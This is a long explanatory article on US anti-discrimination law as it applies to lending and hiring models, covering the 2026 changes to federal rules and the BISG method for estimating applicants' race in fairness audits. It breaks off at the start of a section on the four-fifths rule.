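# What automated tools can and cannot verify when a lending or hiring model is checked against anti-discrimination law

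## What the law asks of a lending or hiring model and which rules apply now

Lenders and employers in the United States use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and whose job application a recruiter reads. The laws that forbid loan officers and hiring managers to discriminate also apply to these models. Before launching a model, a firm can run a checking tool, which is software that tests the model's inputs, scores and decisions against those laws. The software does the arithmetic well, but interpreting the results under the law is a separate task. Since 2025, the federal government has been withdrawing much of the guidance that explained how to do it.

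Suppose a bank wants to launch a model for unsecured personal loans. The model uses an application and a credit report to produce a score from 0 to 1,000, and the bank approves everyone who scores at least 620. A checking tool takes in the features (income, existing debts, missed payments, months at the current address), the scores, and the approvals and denials. It also needs each applicant's membership in a protected class, a group defined by a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. The bank often has to estimate this membership. The tool reports approval rates for each group and lists features that correlate with race or sex. More comprehensive tools also produce alternative versions of the model and draft the reasons given to rejected applicants. The inputs and outputs are much the same for an employer's résumé screener, with "recommended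 for interview" in place of "approved".

Fairlearn, started at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, started at IBM, are free code libraries that data scientists run on their firm's own data. Commercial products such as SolasAI and FairPlay also search for alternative models and produce reports for a lender's compliance staff, while vendors such as Holistic AI sell audits of hiring software. None of these tools or audits can establish that a model is lawful.

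### Two theories of discrimination

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected class, either openly or through a proxy (an input that reveals membership in the class). A bank would commit it by feeding sex into its model or setting a lower cut-off for one sex, even if it meant well. A bank would also commit it by choosing a proxy in order to keep a group out.

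Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice falls harder on one group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended to discriminate. The theory comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements had little to do with performing the jobs and fell harder on Black applicants and employees. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because it concluded that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

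One feature of the loan model, months at the current address, shows the difference between disparate treatment and disparate impact. The feature doesn't mention race, but renters move more often than owners, so if one racial group rents more than another, the feature will lower that group's scores. Under disparate treatment, the bank has a problem only if it kept the feature because of that effect, while under disparate impact it has to justify the feature whatever its reasons were. A checking tool can compute the correlation between the feature and race, but evidence of the bank's purpose has to come from emails, meeting notes and testimony.

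### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, has contained a framework for these cases since Congress amended it in 1991. A case that reaches judgment goes through three steps:

1. The applicant who sues shows that the employer uses a particular practice and that this practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to demonstrate that the practice is job related and "consistent with business necessity".
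3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity.

Suppose a résumé screener recommends half of the men who apply and a third of the women. The first step is to determine whether the screener causes that gap, and which part of the screener is responsible. The statute allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements, which matters for models whose features interact. At the second step, the employer usually brings a validity study, which is evidence that a hiring test measures or predicts job performance. At the third, someone retrains the screener without, for example, data on gaps in employment history. If the new version predicts performance as well and recommends more women, the employer will have to explain why it keeps the old one. Software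 can carry out most of the first and third steps. For the second, it needs records of job performance, which exist only for the people the employer hired.

The word "particular" in the first step reflects *Wards Cove*, a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. The workers relied on statistics that showed mostly nonwhite workers in the cannery jobs and mostly white workers elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that such figures were not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice responsible for the disparity. It also held that they had to persuade the court that the company's justification failed. In 1991 Congress reversed the holding on the burden of persuasion but kept the requirement to identify a practice, as the Office of Legal Counsel notes. A tool should therefore compare the people who went through the screener with one another, not the firm's workforce with the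 local population.

An employer that finds a disparity cannot adjust the results for that reason alone. New Haven's fire department threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had outperformed the others, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost a disparate impact case. The Court still allowed employers to consider, before they give a test, how to design it fairly for every group. Much of the case for running a checking tool before launch rests on this distinction between designing a test and discarding its results, which the Justice Department's current position makes less secure.

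### The federal statutes

Six federal statutes bear on the lending and hiring models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the credit rules, reviews the status of disparate impact under several of these statutes in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

| Statute | What it covers | Disparate impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment; race, color, religion, sex, national origin | In the statute since 1991 |
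| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment; people aged 40 or over | The Supreme Court allowed them in 2005; appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago have refused them to outside job applicants |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Employment, public services and businesses open to the public; disability | The employment title bars standards that have a discriminatory effect |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | Any aspect of a credit transaction; race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, public-assistance income, use of consumer-credit rights | In dispute |
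| Fair Housing Act | Sale, rental and financing of homes; race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status, national origin | The Supreme Court allowed them in 2015 |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Consumer reports used in lending and hiring; accuracy, permitted uses, notices | None; it is not a discrimination law |

A mortgage model falls under both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, while a personal-loan model falls only under ECOA. If a bank's two models use the same features and produce the same gap in approvals, the theory of liability is therefore settled for mortgages but contested for personal loans.

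### The credit rule of 2026

Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directs how agencies write rules and enforce the law, but it does not repeal any statute or bind judges.

The bureau carried it out for lending through Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Since 1977 the regulation had included a statement that Congress intended an "effects test", the older name for disparate impact, to apply to creditworthiness. The bureau published its final rule, Federal Register document 2026-07804, on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a notice to Congress from the Government Accountability Office. It replaces the old statement with the opposite one. Under the new official commentary, neutral criteria violate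 ECOA only where they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic.

For the personal-loan model, the bank may now use months at the current address under Regulation B unless it chose or uses that variable with the intention of discriminating. A tool can still check several other requirements. A statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age if it does not count an older applicant's age against them, but it may not use any other protected characteristic as a variable. The lender must also revalidate the system on its own data often enough to keep it statistically sound. The rule now bars for-profit lenders from responding to a gap between groups by using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program. These programs lend to people whom ordinary standards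 would shut out.

The CFPB bases its argument on ECOA's wording. When the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims, it has looked for statutory language about the results of an action, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act and "otherwise adversely affect" in the age discrimination law. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on a prohibited basis, and the CFPB finds no language about results there or elsewhere in the Act. The bureau also worries that lenders afraid of liability may start considering race when they design their policies, or drop innovations that would have widened access to credit.

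The bureau received about 64,500 comments, and most of them opposed the rule. Some opponents cited a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices and cited *Griggs*. The bureau replied that a committee report is not a statute. Others noted that ECOA makes the extent to which a violation was intentional a factor in punitive damages, which seems to presuppose that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replied that the clause may only distinguish degrees of intent, down to recklessness. One consumer group said that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. Opponents also said that intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision, and that the bureau had offered no example of a lender using race to avoid liability.

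The weakest part of the bureau's reading is how it distinguishes section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home lending. That section forbids lenders to discriminate "because of race" and contains no results language either, yet in *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that it allows disparate impact claims. ECOA's prohibition has a similar structure. The bureau replies that section 805 also contains an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless unless disparate impact claims existed. ECOA's exemptions, it says, such as the one for using age in a credit score, only excuse what would otherwise be disparate treatment. That difference is real, and the Court relied on the appraiser exemption. But Congress added the exemption well after it passed section 805, as the bureau concedes in a footnote, so it is weak evidence of what the original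 words meant.

Courts will decide whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) they interpret statutes for themselves, without giving the CFPB's reading special weight. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows these claims, though with little discussion of the text, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026) predicted prompt lawsuits from consumer groups. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* also named state attorneys general as likely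 plaintiffs and suggested the litigation could take years.

*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes the rule as a break with 50 years of consistent authority. That overstates the courts' part, since few of them have examined ECOA's text. Still, a bank would be unwise to treat the question as closed. ECOA gives applicants five years to sue, so a judge in 2031 may apply a different reading of the law to an application that the model rejects today. Some of the rule's supporters seem to expect testing to continue. Trade groups asked the bureau to confirm that lenders could keep estimating their applicants' demographics, because the Fair Housing Act and state laws would still require them to look at effects.

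### The Justice Department's opinion on hiring

Title VII was a harder problem for the government because disparate impact is written into the statute, which no agency can change. In February 2026 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, asked the Justice Department whether its disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission had been applying them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered on June 9 that they were not.

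Starting from the New Haven case, the Office argues that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that faces liability for disparities alone will make decisions by race to avoid them. It reasons that the government may not discriminate by race itself or push employers into doing so. The Office therefore reads the statute as a way to detect hidden intent. Under this reading, a disparity should lead to liability only when it supports a strong inference that the employer discriminated on purpose. The Office relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in that way.

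Three "corrections" follow, one for each step of the case.

The applicant must show, from the first court filing onward, that the challenged practice caused the disparity, rather than an outside factor or another of the employer's practices. If a résumé screener recommends men and women at different rates, that gap would not be enough if the men and women who applied had different qualifications.

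The correction on business necessity goes furthest. An employer would only have to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and diploma requirements would count as job related from the start, and only arbitrary practices with no plausible link to the job could create liability. Validity studies would become optional for most employers. Almost no commercial screening model would be likely to fail this test, because a vendor can nearly always name some plausible connection between a feature and the work.

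To rely on an alternative practice, the applicant must prove that it would cause less disparity and serve the employer equally well, taking cost and inconvenience into account. If its cost or effectiveness is open to reasonable debate, the employer wins. Under this standard, a tool that finds a second model with a smaller gap but slightly lower accuracy would help the applicant very little.

Some of the corrections fit the statute better than others. The causation requirement has firm support in *Wards Cove* and in *Inclusive Communities*, where the Court warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. The reading of business necessity is much more open to challenge. In *Griggs* the Court imposed liability although the lower courts had found no intent, and the Office has to explain this by suggesting that those findings were doubtful because Duke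 Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Congress also put the burden of persuasion on the employer in 1991, and that burden would matter little if most practices were presumed to be job related. The Office cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement that alternatives be equally effective, but the statute directs courts to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision. An earlier opinion that four justices joined contains similar language, so the point is arguable.

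Federal agencies have long treated the Office's opinions as binding, but courts do not. After filing a charge with the EEOC, a rejected applicant can take a Title VII claim to court even if the commission does not pursue it. An employer can therefore learn from the opinion what to expect from federal investigators, but a private plaintiff's lawyer will argue from the statute and court decisions.

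A checking tool is still useful even if one accepts the government's opinion. Statistics can still be used as evidence of intentional discrimination, including in cases about a "pattern or practice" across a whole employer. The Office also insists that disparate impact protects majority groups on the same terms as minorities, so a tool should compare every group, not only those with a history of exclusion. The opinion excludes age discrimination from its analysis because age does not raise the same constitutional issue.

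Other parts of the Office's reasoning count against testing. The Office treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose was to alter the racial balance, and it makes no exception for changes before launch. It also objects that an employer often cannot know whether it has a disparity until it runs a study, and that the old rules therefore put race into the evaluation of nearly every practice. On this view, an employer that replaces one screener with another because the second selects more Black applicants would be creating evidence against itself. *Ricci* supports the opposite view because it left room for fair design, and no Supreme Court decision has yet reconciled the two for a model that nobody has used.

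### The Uniform Guidelines and the housing rule

The opinion is directed mainly at the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted together in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it in the way they require. They are also the source of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for deciding when a gap in selection rates calls for scrutiny. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study showing that test scores predict performance and 19 for one showing that a test's content represents the job. It considers this far more than Title VII requires.

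The Guidelines were still in force at the date of the opinion, but individual agencies have since begun dropping them. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its regulations. That rule took effect on July 31 and will have limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC's copy matters more for those employers. The commission sent a rescission to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported, and its regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. No report of a final rescission had appeared by early December. National Law Review notes that, according to the commission's summary, the rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and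 apply the Guidelines. The Labor Department has its own copy, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June, according to the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*.

An employer that planned its validity studies around the Guidelines should therefore treat them as still in force at the EEOC but near their end there. Without them, employers would lose the government's instructions for proving that a test is job related, but they would still have to prove it when an applicant sues. Judges who have relied on the Guidelines for decades may still find them useful.

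The commission has already withdrawn two related documents. On June 29 it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective July 6, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defense. This makes it riskier for an employer to respond to a tool's findings with any preference by race or sex. The commission has also revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. Title VII still applies to screening that uses such records, but employers no longer have that federal guidance on how to use them.

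The Department of Housing and Urban Development restored a separate effects rule for housing in 2023. In January 2026 it proposed to delete the rule and leave the standard to the courts. The proposal matters less to a mortgage lender than the credit rule does, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision rests on the Fair Housing Act itself and holds with or without the regulation. If the rule is deleted, lenders would lose an official account of how the burdens of proof work.

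### State, city and European rules

States can forbid more than Congress does. American Banker says strict rules in California, Massachusetts and New Jersey leave banks with a "compliance minefield" after the federal change. Several places have also written rules specifically for automated decisions.

| Place | Rule | What it asks | Start date in the adopted text (check for later changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
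| New Jersey | Division on Civil Rights rules on disparate impact | Justification for practices with a disparate impact in employment, housing and lending | December 2025 |
| California | Civil Rights Council rules on automated-decision systems | No discriminatory use in employment; bias testing counts as evidence | October 1, 2025 |
| Illinois | Public Act 103-0804 | No AI with discriminatory effect in employment, no ZIP codes as a proxy; notice to applicants and employees | January 1, 2026 |
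| Colorado | Senate Bill 24-205 | Reasonable care and impact assessments, for lending and hiring | February 1, 2026, later postponed to June 30, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Public Act 25-113 | Impact assessments for profiling behind significant decisions about consumers | July 1, 2026 |
| New York City | Local Law 144 of 2021 | Yearly independent bias audit of hiring and promotion tools | Enforcement from July 5, 2023 |

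Only New York City's law prescribes a specific statistical audit. Colorado and Connecticut require written assessments, which are hard to complete without test results. New Jersey, California and Illinois encourage testing indirectly, because a firm that is liable for its model's effects has good reason to measure them. Colorado's legislature postponed its statute before it took effect, so the dates in this section still need a lawyer's check.

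The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. A lender that uses a credit-scoring system must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. A firm with European applicants needs to confirm which date now applies. The Act has no equivalent of the American four-fifths rule, so passing that test does not establish compliance with the Act.

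### Which tests to switch on

The tool should run some checks every time, because no agency or court has narrowed the law behind them. It should confirm that the inputs include no protected characteristic except age where its use is permitted, that the model does not count age against older borrowers, and that no feature acts as a proxy for race or sex without a documented business reason.

Which other checks are needed depends on the product and the place. For personal loans, Regulation B no longer calls for comparing approval rates or searching for alternatives. A bank still has reason to do both if it lends in New Jersey, or in a part of the country where the appeals court has accepted disparate impact claims under ECOA. If it also uses the model for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act gives it reason to do so in every state. An employer should keep comparing selection rates for any résumé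 screener it uses in the United States, because applicants can sue under Title VII whatever the EEOC does. For jobs in New York City it must add the yearly audit, and for jobs in Illinois the checking tool should flag any use of ZIP codes.

Which rules apply depends on the date as much as the place. Loan decisions made in June 2026 and August 2026 fall under different versions of Regulation B, and a validity study from this December may still be in use after the federal guidelines that shaped it are no longer in force. If a tool stores each result with the date, the product, the applicant's state and the version of the rules behind the test, a lawyer can later work out what the firm had to check and when.

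## Obtaining or estimating applicants' protected characteristics

A checking tool needs data on each applicant's race to compare approval rates by race, and the bank with the personal-loan model doesn't have it. On its application form, the bank asks for a name, an address, income and debts. Federal law generally forbids the bank to ask about race, so it usually has to work from an estimate. An employer may ask, but many job applicants leave the question blank.

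### What a lender may ask

The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction. The exceptions are narrow:

- For credit secured by the applicant's home, the lender must ask for certain details so that regulators can monitor compliance. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act also makes many lenders report race, ethnicity and sex.
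- For some small-business loans, the lender must ask about the race, ethnicity and sex of the principal owners.
- A lender that had to report mortgage or small-business data in any of the past five years may, in several situations, go on collecting it.
- A court, an enforcement agency, or another federal, state or local rule may require the information.
- A special purpose credit program may ask for what it needs to decide who is eligible, within the new limits on for-profit lenders.
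- A lender may ask as part of a "self-test" of its own compliance.
- An application form may offer a choice of title, such as Ms. or Mr., if it says that the choice is optional.

The small-business exception will not produce much data soon. Lenders have until January 1, 2028 to comply, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026). The rule now applies only to lenders that make at least 1,000 covered loans a year, and only to businesses with up to $1 million in revenue. It also drops the finer categories of race and ethnicity, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

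For personal loans, the self-test is the only exception that a bank can use on its own initiative. The bank must tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is asking to monitor its compliance with ECOA, and that the law forbids it to discriminate because of an answer or a refusal. It must also disclose any plan to fill in missing answers from appearance or surname. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the results of a voluntary self-test are privileged, but a bank that finds a problem must correct it to keep the privilege. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15*, this requirement applies when the results show that a violation is more likely than not. Since a gap in approvals no longer violates Regulation B by itself, fewer results should now meet that threshold.

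Lenders have been wary of collecting real demographic data. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in the lending industry and found that a CFPB white paper on estimating race had given many firms a way to test their models without asking applicants their race.

### Self-reports and mortgage records

The best source for an applicant's protected characteristics is the applicant's own answer, because an estimate is a guess at that answer. Title VII does not forbid employers to ask, and many ask about race and sex on a voluntary form that the recruiter doesn't see. The simplest way to handle applicants who don't answer is to drop them from the comparison. This shrinks the sample, but it doesn't bias the comparison if, within each group, the applicants who answered fared as well as those who didn't.

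Suppose a résumé screener recommends 120 of 400 Black applicants (30%) and half of the white applicants. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 0.60. But the employer sends the form asking for applicants' race after the first screening, when rejected applicants have less reason to reply. Among Black applicants, 96 of the 120 recommended reply, but only 140 of the 280 rejected do. White applicants reply at the same rate whether or not they were recommended, so their measured selection rate is still 50%. Among those who reply, the Black selection rate is 96 out of 236, or 41%, and the impact ratio rises to 0.81. The screener now passes the four-fifths rule, although its decisions haven't changed. An employer can avoid this by asking everyone when they apply.

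Late answers can have a similar effect. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) followed the health records of a fixed group of patients from early 2018 and found that delays in reporting race distorted the measured disparities between groups. Filling the gaps with estimates did not reliably correct the distortion. An employer faces the same problem if it runs its audit before all the forms are in.

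Mortgage lenders have better records of applicants' race because they must ask about it, although applicants may decline to answer. The public mortgage data include race and the lender's decision but not names, so researchers use the data mainly to compare location-based estimates of race with the race applicants reported.

A bank that makes both mortgages and personal loans can test its estimation method on its mortgage applicants, because it has their names, addresses and reported race. It can then see how far the estimated gap differs from the real one. People who apply for mortgages differ from those who apply for small unsecured loans, so the result is only a guide to the error in the personal-loan figures.

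### How BISG works

When self-reports are missing, lenders usually use BISG (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding), which estimates a person's race or ethnicity from surname and address. It comes from health care research in 2008 and 2009. The CFPB used it in its 2013 auto loan case against Ally Bank, which led to a $98 million settlement (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). Critics questioned whether estimates could support a penalty of that size.

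The method starts with a census table of surnames, which gives the share of people with surname s who belong to each racial group r, written P(r | s). It then uses census figures for the applicant's neighborhood g to work out what share of each group's national population lives there, P(g | r). Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

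The division makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the exact version of the rule, the second factor would be P(g | r, s), the chance that someone of race r with surname s lives in neighborhood g. Census tables are not that detailed, so BISG uses P(g | r) instead. This assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) considers this assumption often implausible, for example because relatives who share a surname may live near one another.

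The table below shows the calculation for one applicant, using invented numbers. The last two columns add the first name, as a variant called BIFSG does. BIFSG multiplies each product by P(f | r), the share of group r with first name f, and divides each result by the new total.

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Group members living in the neighborhood, per million nationwide | Product | BISG estimate | People with this first name, per 1,000 | Estimate with first name |
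|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.50 | 5 | 2.5 | 9% | 4 | 28% |
| Black | 0.40 | 60 | 24 | 88% | 1 | 68% |
| Other | 0.10 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 3% | 2 | 4% |

The surname alone suggests that the applicant is white, but adding the address raises the estimated chance that the applicant is Black to 88%. If the neighborhood figures were 17, 5 and 5 per million, an applicant with the same surname would have an estimated 77% chance of being white. For the original address, adding the first name lowers the estimated chance that the applicant is Black from 88% to 68%, assuming that first names are unrelated to surnames and addresses within each racial group.

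*ℓBISG* (2026), a newer variant, uses lists of names for each group instead of a table of surname frequencies. It performed as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina.

### From probabilities to an approval gap

A tool can turn these probabilities into approval rates in two ways. It can assign each applicant to the likeliest group, often after discarding everyone whose highest probability falls below some threshold, such as 80%. Or it can count each applicant partly in every group, so that the applicant above adds 0.88 of a person to the Black total and 0.09 to the white total. If p is the probability that an applicant belongs to the group, and y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, then:

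weighted approval rate = sum of (p × y) ÷ sum of p

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how much the choice of estimation method can matter. A rich neighborhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 percentage points. Assigning all applicants to the majority group in their neighborhood gives a gap of 100 points, while weighting them by the neighborhood's proportions of A and B gives the correct 40.

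Weighting works here because the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each neighborhood. If it instead approved 80% of A and 70% of B in the rich neighborhood, and 30% of A and 20% of B in the poor one, the true gap would be 30 points. Assigning everyone to their most likely group would give an estimate of 54 points, while weighting would give only 22. Weighting misses most of the difference between neighbors of different groups, the kind of difference that would be central to a disparate treatment claim.

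The same pattern appeared in about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Chen and colleagues estimated race from location alone because the public data have no names. Assigning each applicant to the most likely group overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Raising the probability threshold for assignment from 50% to 90% increased both the overstatement and the share of applicants left unassigned, which rose from 6.5% to 63%. The lower threshold did better only because two errors partly cancelled out, so it may not do better on another lender's data.

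In principle, a bank could remove the bias from weighting by adding every feature that the lending model uses to the inputs for estimating race. Those features completely determine the decision, so once the estimates account for them, the decision has no further link to race. But the bank would need data that connect race with debts and missed payments, which it rarely has for personal loans.

Kallus and colleagues calculate the full range of gaps between groups that the data allow. Suppose a neighborhood has 100 applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, and the bank approves 50 of them. Without knowing who belongs to which group, a reviewer can't rule out that all 50 approvals went to A, or that all 50 went to B. If 95 of the 100 applicants belong to A, A's approval rate must be between 47% and 53%, but B's could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

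A test of this reasoning on 14,903 mortgage applications used county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide and did not rule out a gap of zero. Surnames would probably narrow them, but the public file has no names, so the improvement can't be measured from it.

A single estimated gap therefore always depends on an assumption. Weighting assumes that race makes no difference to the decision among people with the same surname and address. *ℓBISG* tests a correction called BIRDiE, which assumes that surname makes no difference to the decision among people of the same race in the same place. BIRDiE also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being Black really are Black. Its assumption about surnames is easier to believe for a loan model that doesn't use names, and it can hold even when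 neighbors of different races get different results. The assumption could still fail within a broad group. Vietnamese and Indian applicants, for example, both count as Asian, but they have different surnames and may have different incomes.

### How the estimates compare with self-reported race

Some of the newest tests use voter files, because states such as North Carolina record the race that voters report. Xin and colleagues ran the first-name version on 1.85 million North Carolina voters and assigned each to the most likely group. About 81% of the labels were correct. Of the people the method labeled Black, 74% had reported being Black, but it also labeled about a third of all Black voters (140,072 of 433,825) as white.

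They then gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, and compared the groups. The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than white voters. For the middle column, they replaced each person's premium with the average for their reported group before sorting people by estimated race, which isolates the effect of wrong labels.

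| Group | Reported race | Effect of wrong labels alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

Wrong labels mix the groups together, which by itself shrinks every estimated gap. For Black voters, however, the estimated gap was 29% too large, because both the labeling errors and the premiums depended on where people lived. After adjusting for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still 31% too large. The outcome in this study depends only on age, sex and location, so the error could be different for a loan model that relies on payment history.

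Research on mortgages found that BISG exaggerated gaps. *STRATA* (2025) cites a later study of small-business lending, by Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in which errors in estimated race biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%. Xin and colleagues say the estimates in that study made the gap look smaller than it was.

Because the estimated gap can be too large or too small, a lender can't correct it by a fixed percentage or assume that a model with a small estimated gap has a small real one. Better overall accuracy won't necessarily fix this, since *STRATA* reports that BISG is already right for about 85% of Florida voters.

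Accuracy also differs by group. In the health records that *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* examined, the first-name version scored 93.6 for Hispanic patients but 67.5 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, on a scale where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. The errors also affect other checks and can make a feature look like a weaker proxy for race than it is, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*.

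### Characteristics that the usual estimates leave out

BISG estimates only race and ethnicity. For sex, a lender can use the optional title on the application, such as Mr. or Ms., or guess from the first name. Age is easier for lenders because Regulation B lets them ask for it. Employers often don't have applicants' birth dates and can only estimate age roughly from graduation years.

Most other characteristics have no standard estimate. The census has no question about religion, so no official table links religion to surnames or neighborhoods. *ℓBISG* predicts religious sect in Lebanon from names, which suggests the approach could work elsewhere with suitable lists. American lenders and employers, however, have no accepted version of it.

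An auditor can infer almost nothing about disability from names and addresses, and the Americans with Disabilities Act generally stops employers from asking about it before they make a job offer. BISG's broad Hispanic and Asian groups are too coarse to test for discrimination by national origin. A lender may ask about immigration status, but the answer would not identify a naturalized citizen's country of birth. When someone applies alone for an unsecured loan, the lender can't ask about marital status unless the applicant lives in a community property state or is relying on property in one to repay the loan.

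Firms rarely try to fill these gaps. An engineer told Black and colleagues that tests of credit models mostly covered race and sex, and that firms had little interest in other characteristics because regulators accepted what they were already doing. The tool should list each remaining characteristic as "not tested", because a reader may otherwise assume that the model passed.

### What to print beside each result

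A tool that prints only "impact ratio 0.78" hides most of what a reviewer needs to know. A fuller entry for the personal-loan model, again with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Black-white approval ratio of 0.78 |
| Coverage | 11,300 of 12,000 applications (94%); the bank approved 61% of these and 48% of the rest |
| Method | BISG with 2020 census data, weighted by probability |
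| Range from chance alone | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Result with likeliest group | 0.69 |
| Check against self-reports | Among mortgage applicants, 0.81 with estimated race and 0.76 with reported race |

Coverage matters because BISG needs a surname and an address that match the census tables. In this example, the applicants without a match did worse than the others, so dropping them may have changed the ratio. If the tool uses a threshold, it should also print the threshold and the share of applicants who fell below it.

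The range from 0.74 to 0.82 reflects only chance variation in who applied. It does not include errors in estimating race, so a larger sample would narrow it without improving the race estimates. The last two rows give a sense of those errors. The likeliest-group method puts the ratio well below 0.78, and the mortgage check suggests that weighting makes the gap look smaller than it is. Both suggest that the true ratio is below 0.78, but a reviewer who saw only the range might treat 0.82 as a realistic possibility.

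## Comparing approval and selection rates between groups

Once the tool has each applicant's group, or the probability that the applicant belongs to each group, it can compare the model's approval rates across groups. A reviewer needs to know how large the gap is and whether it could be due to chance. The four-fifths rule measures only the size of the gap, while most courts look first at whether chance could explain it, and the two tests often give different results.

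### The four-fifths rule

If a lender approves 30% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80, the lowest value that satisfies the four-fifths rule.

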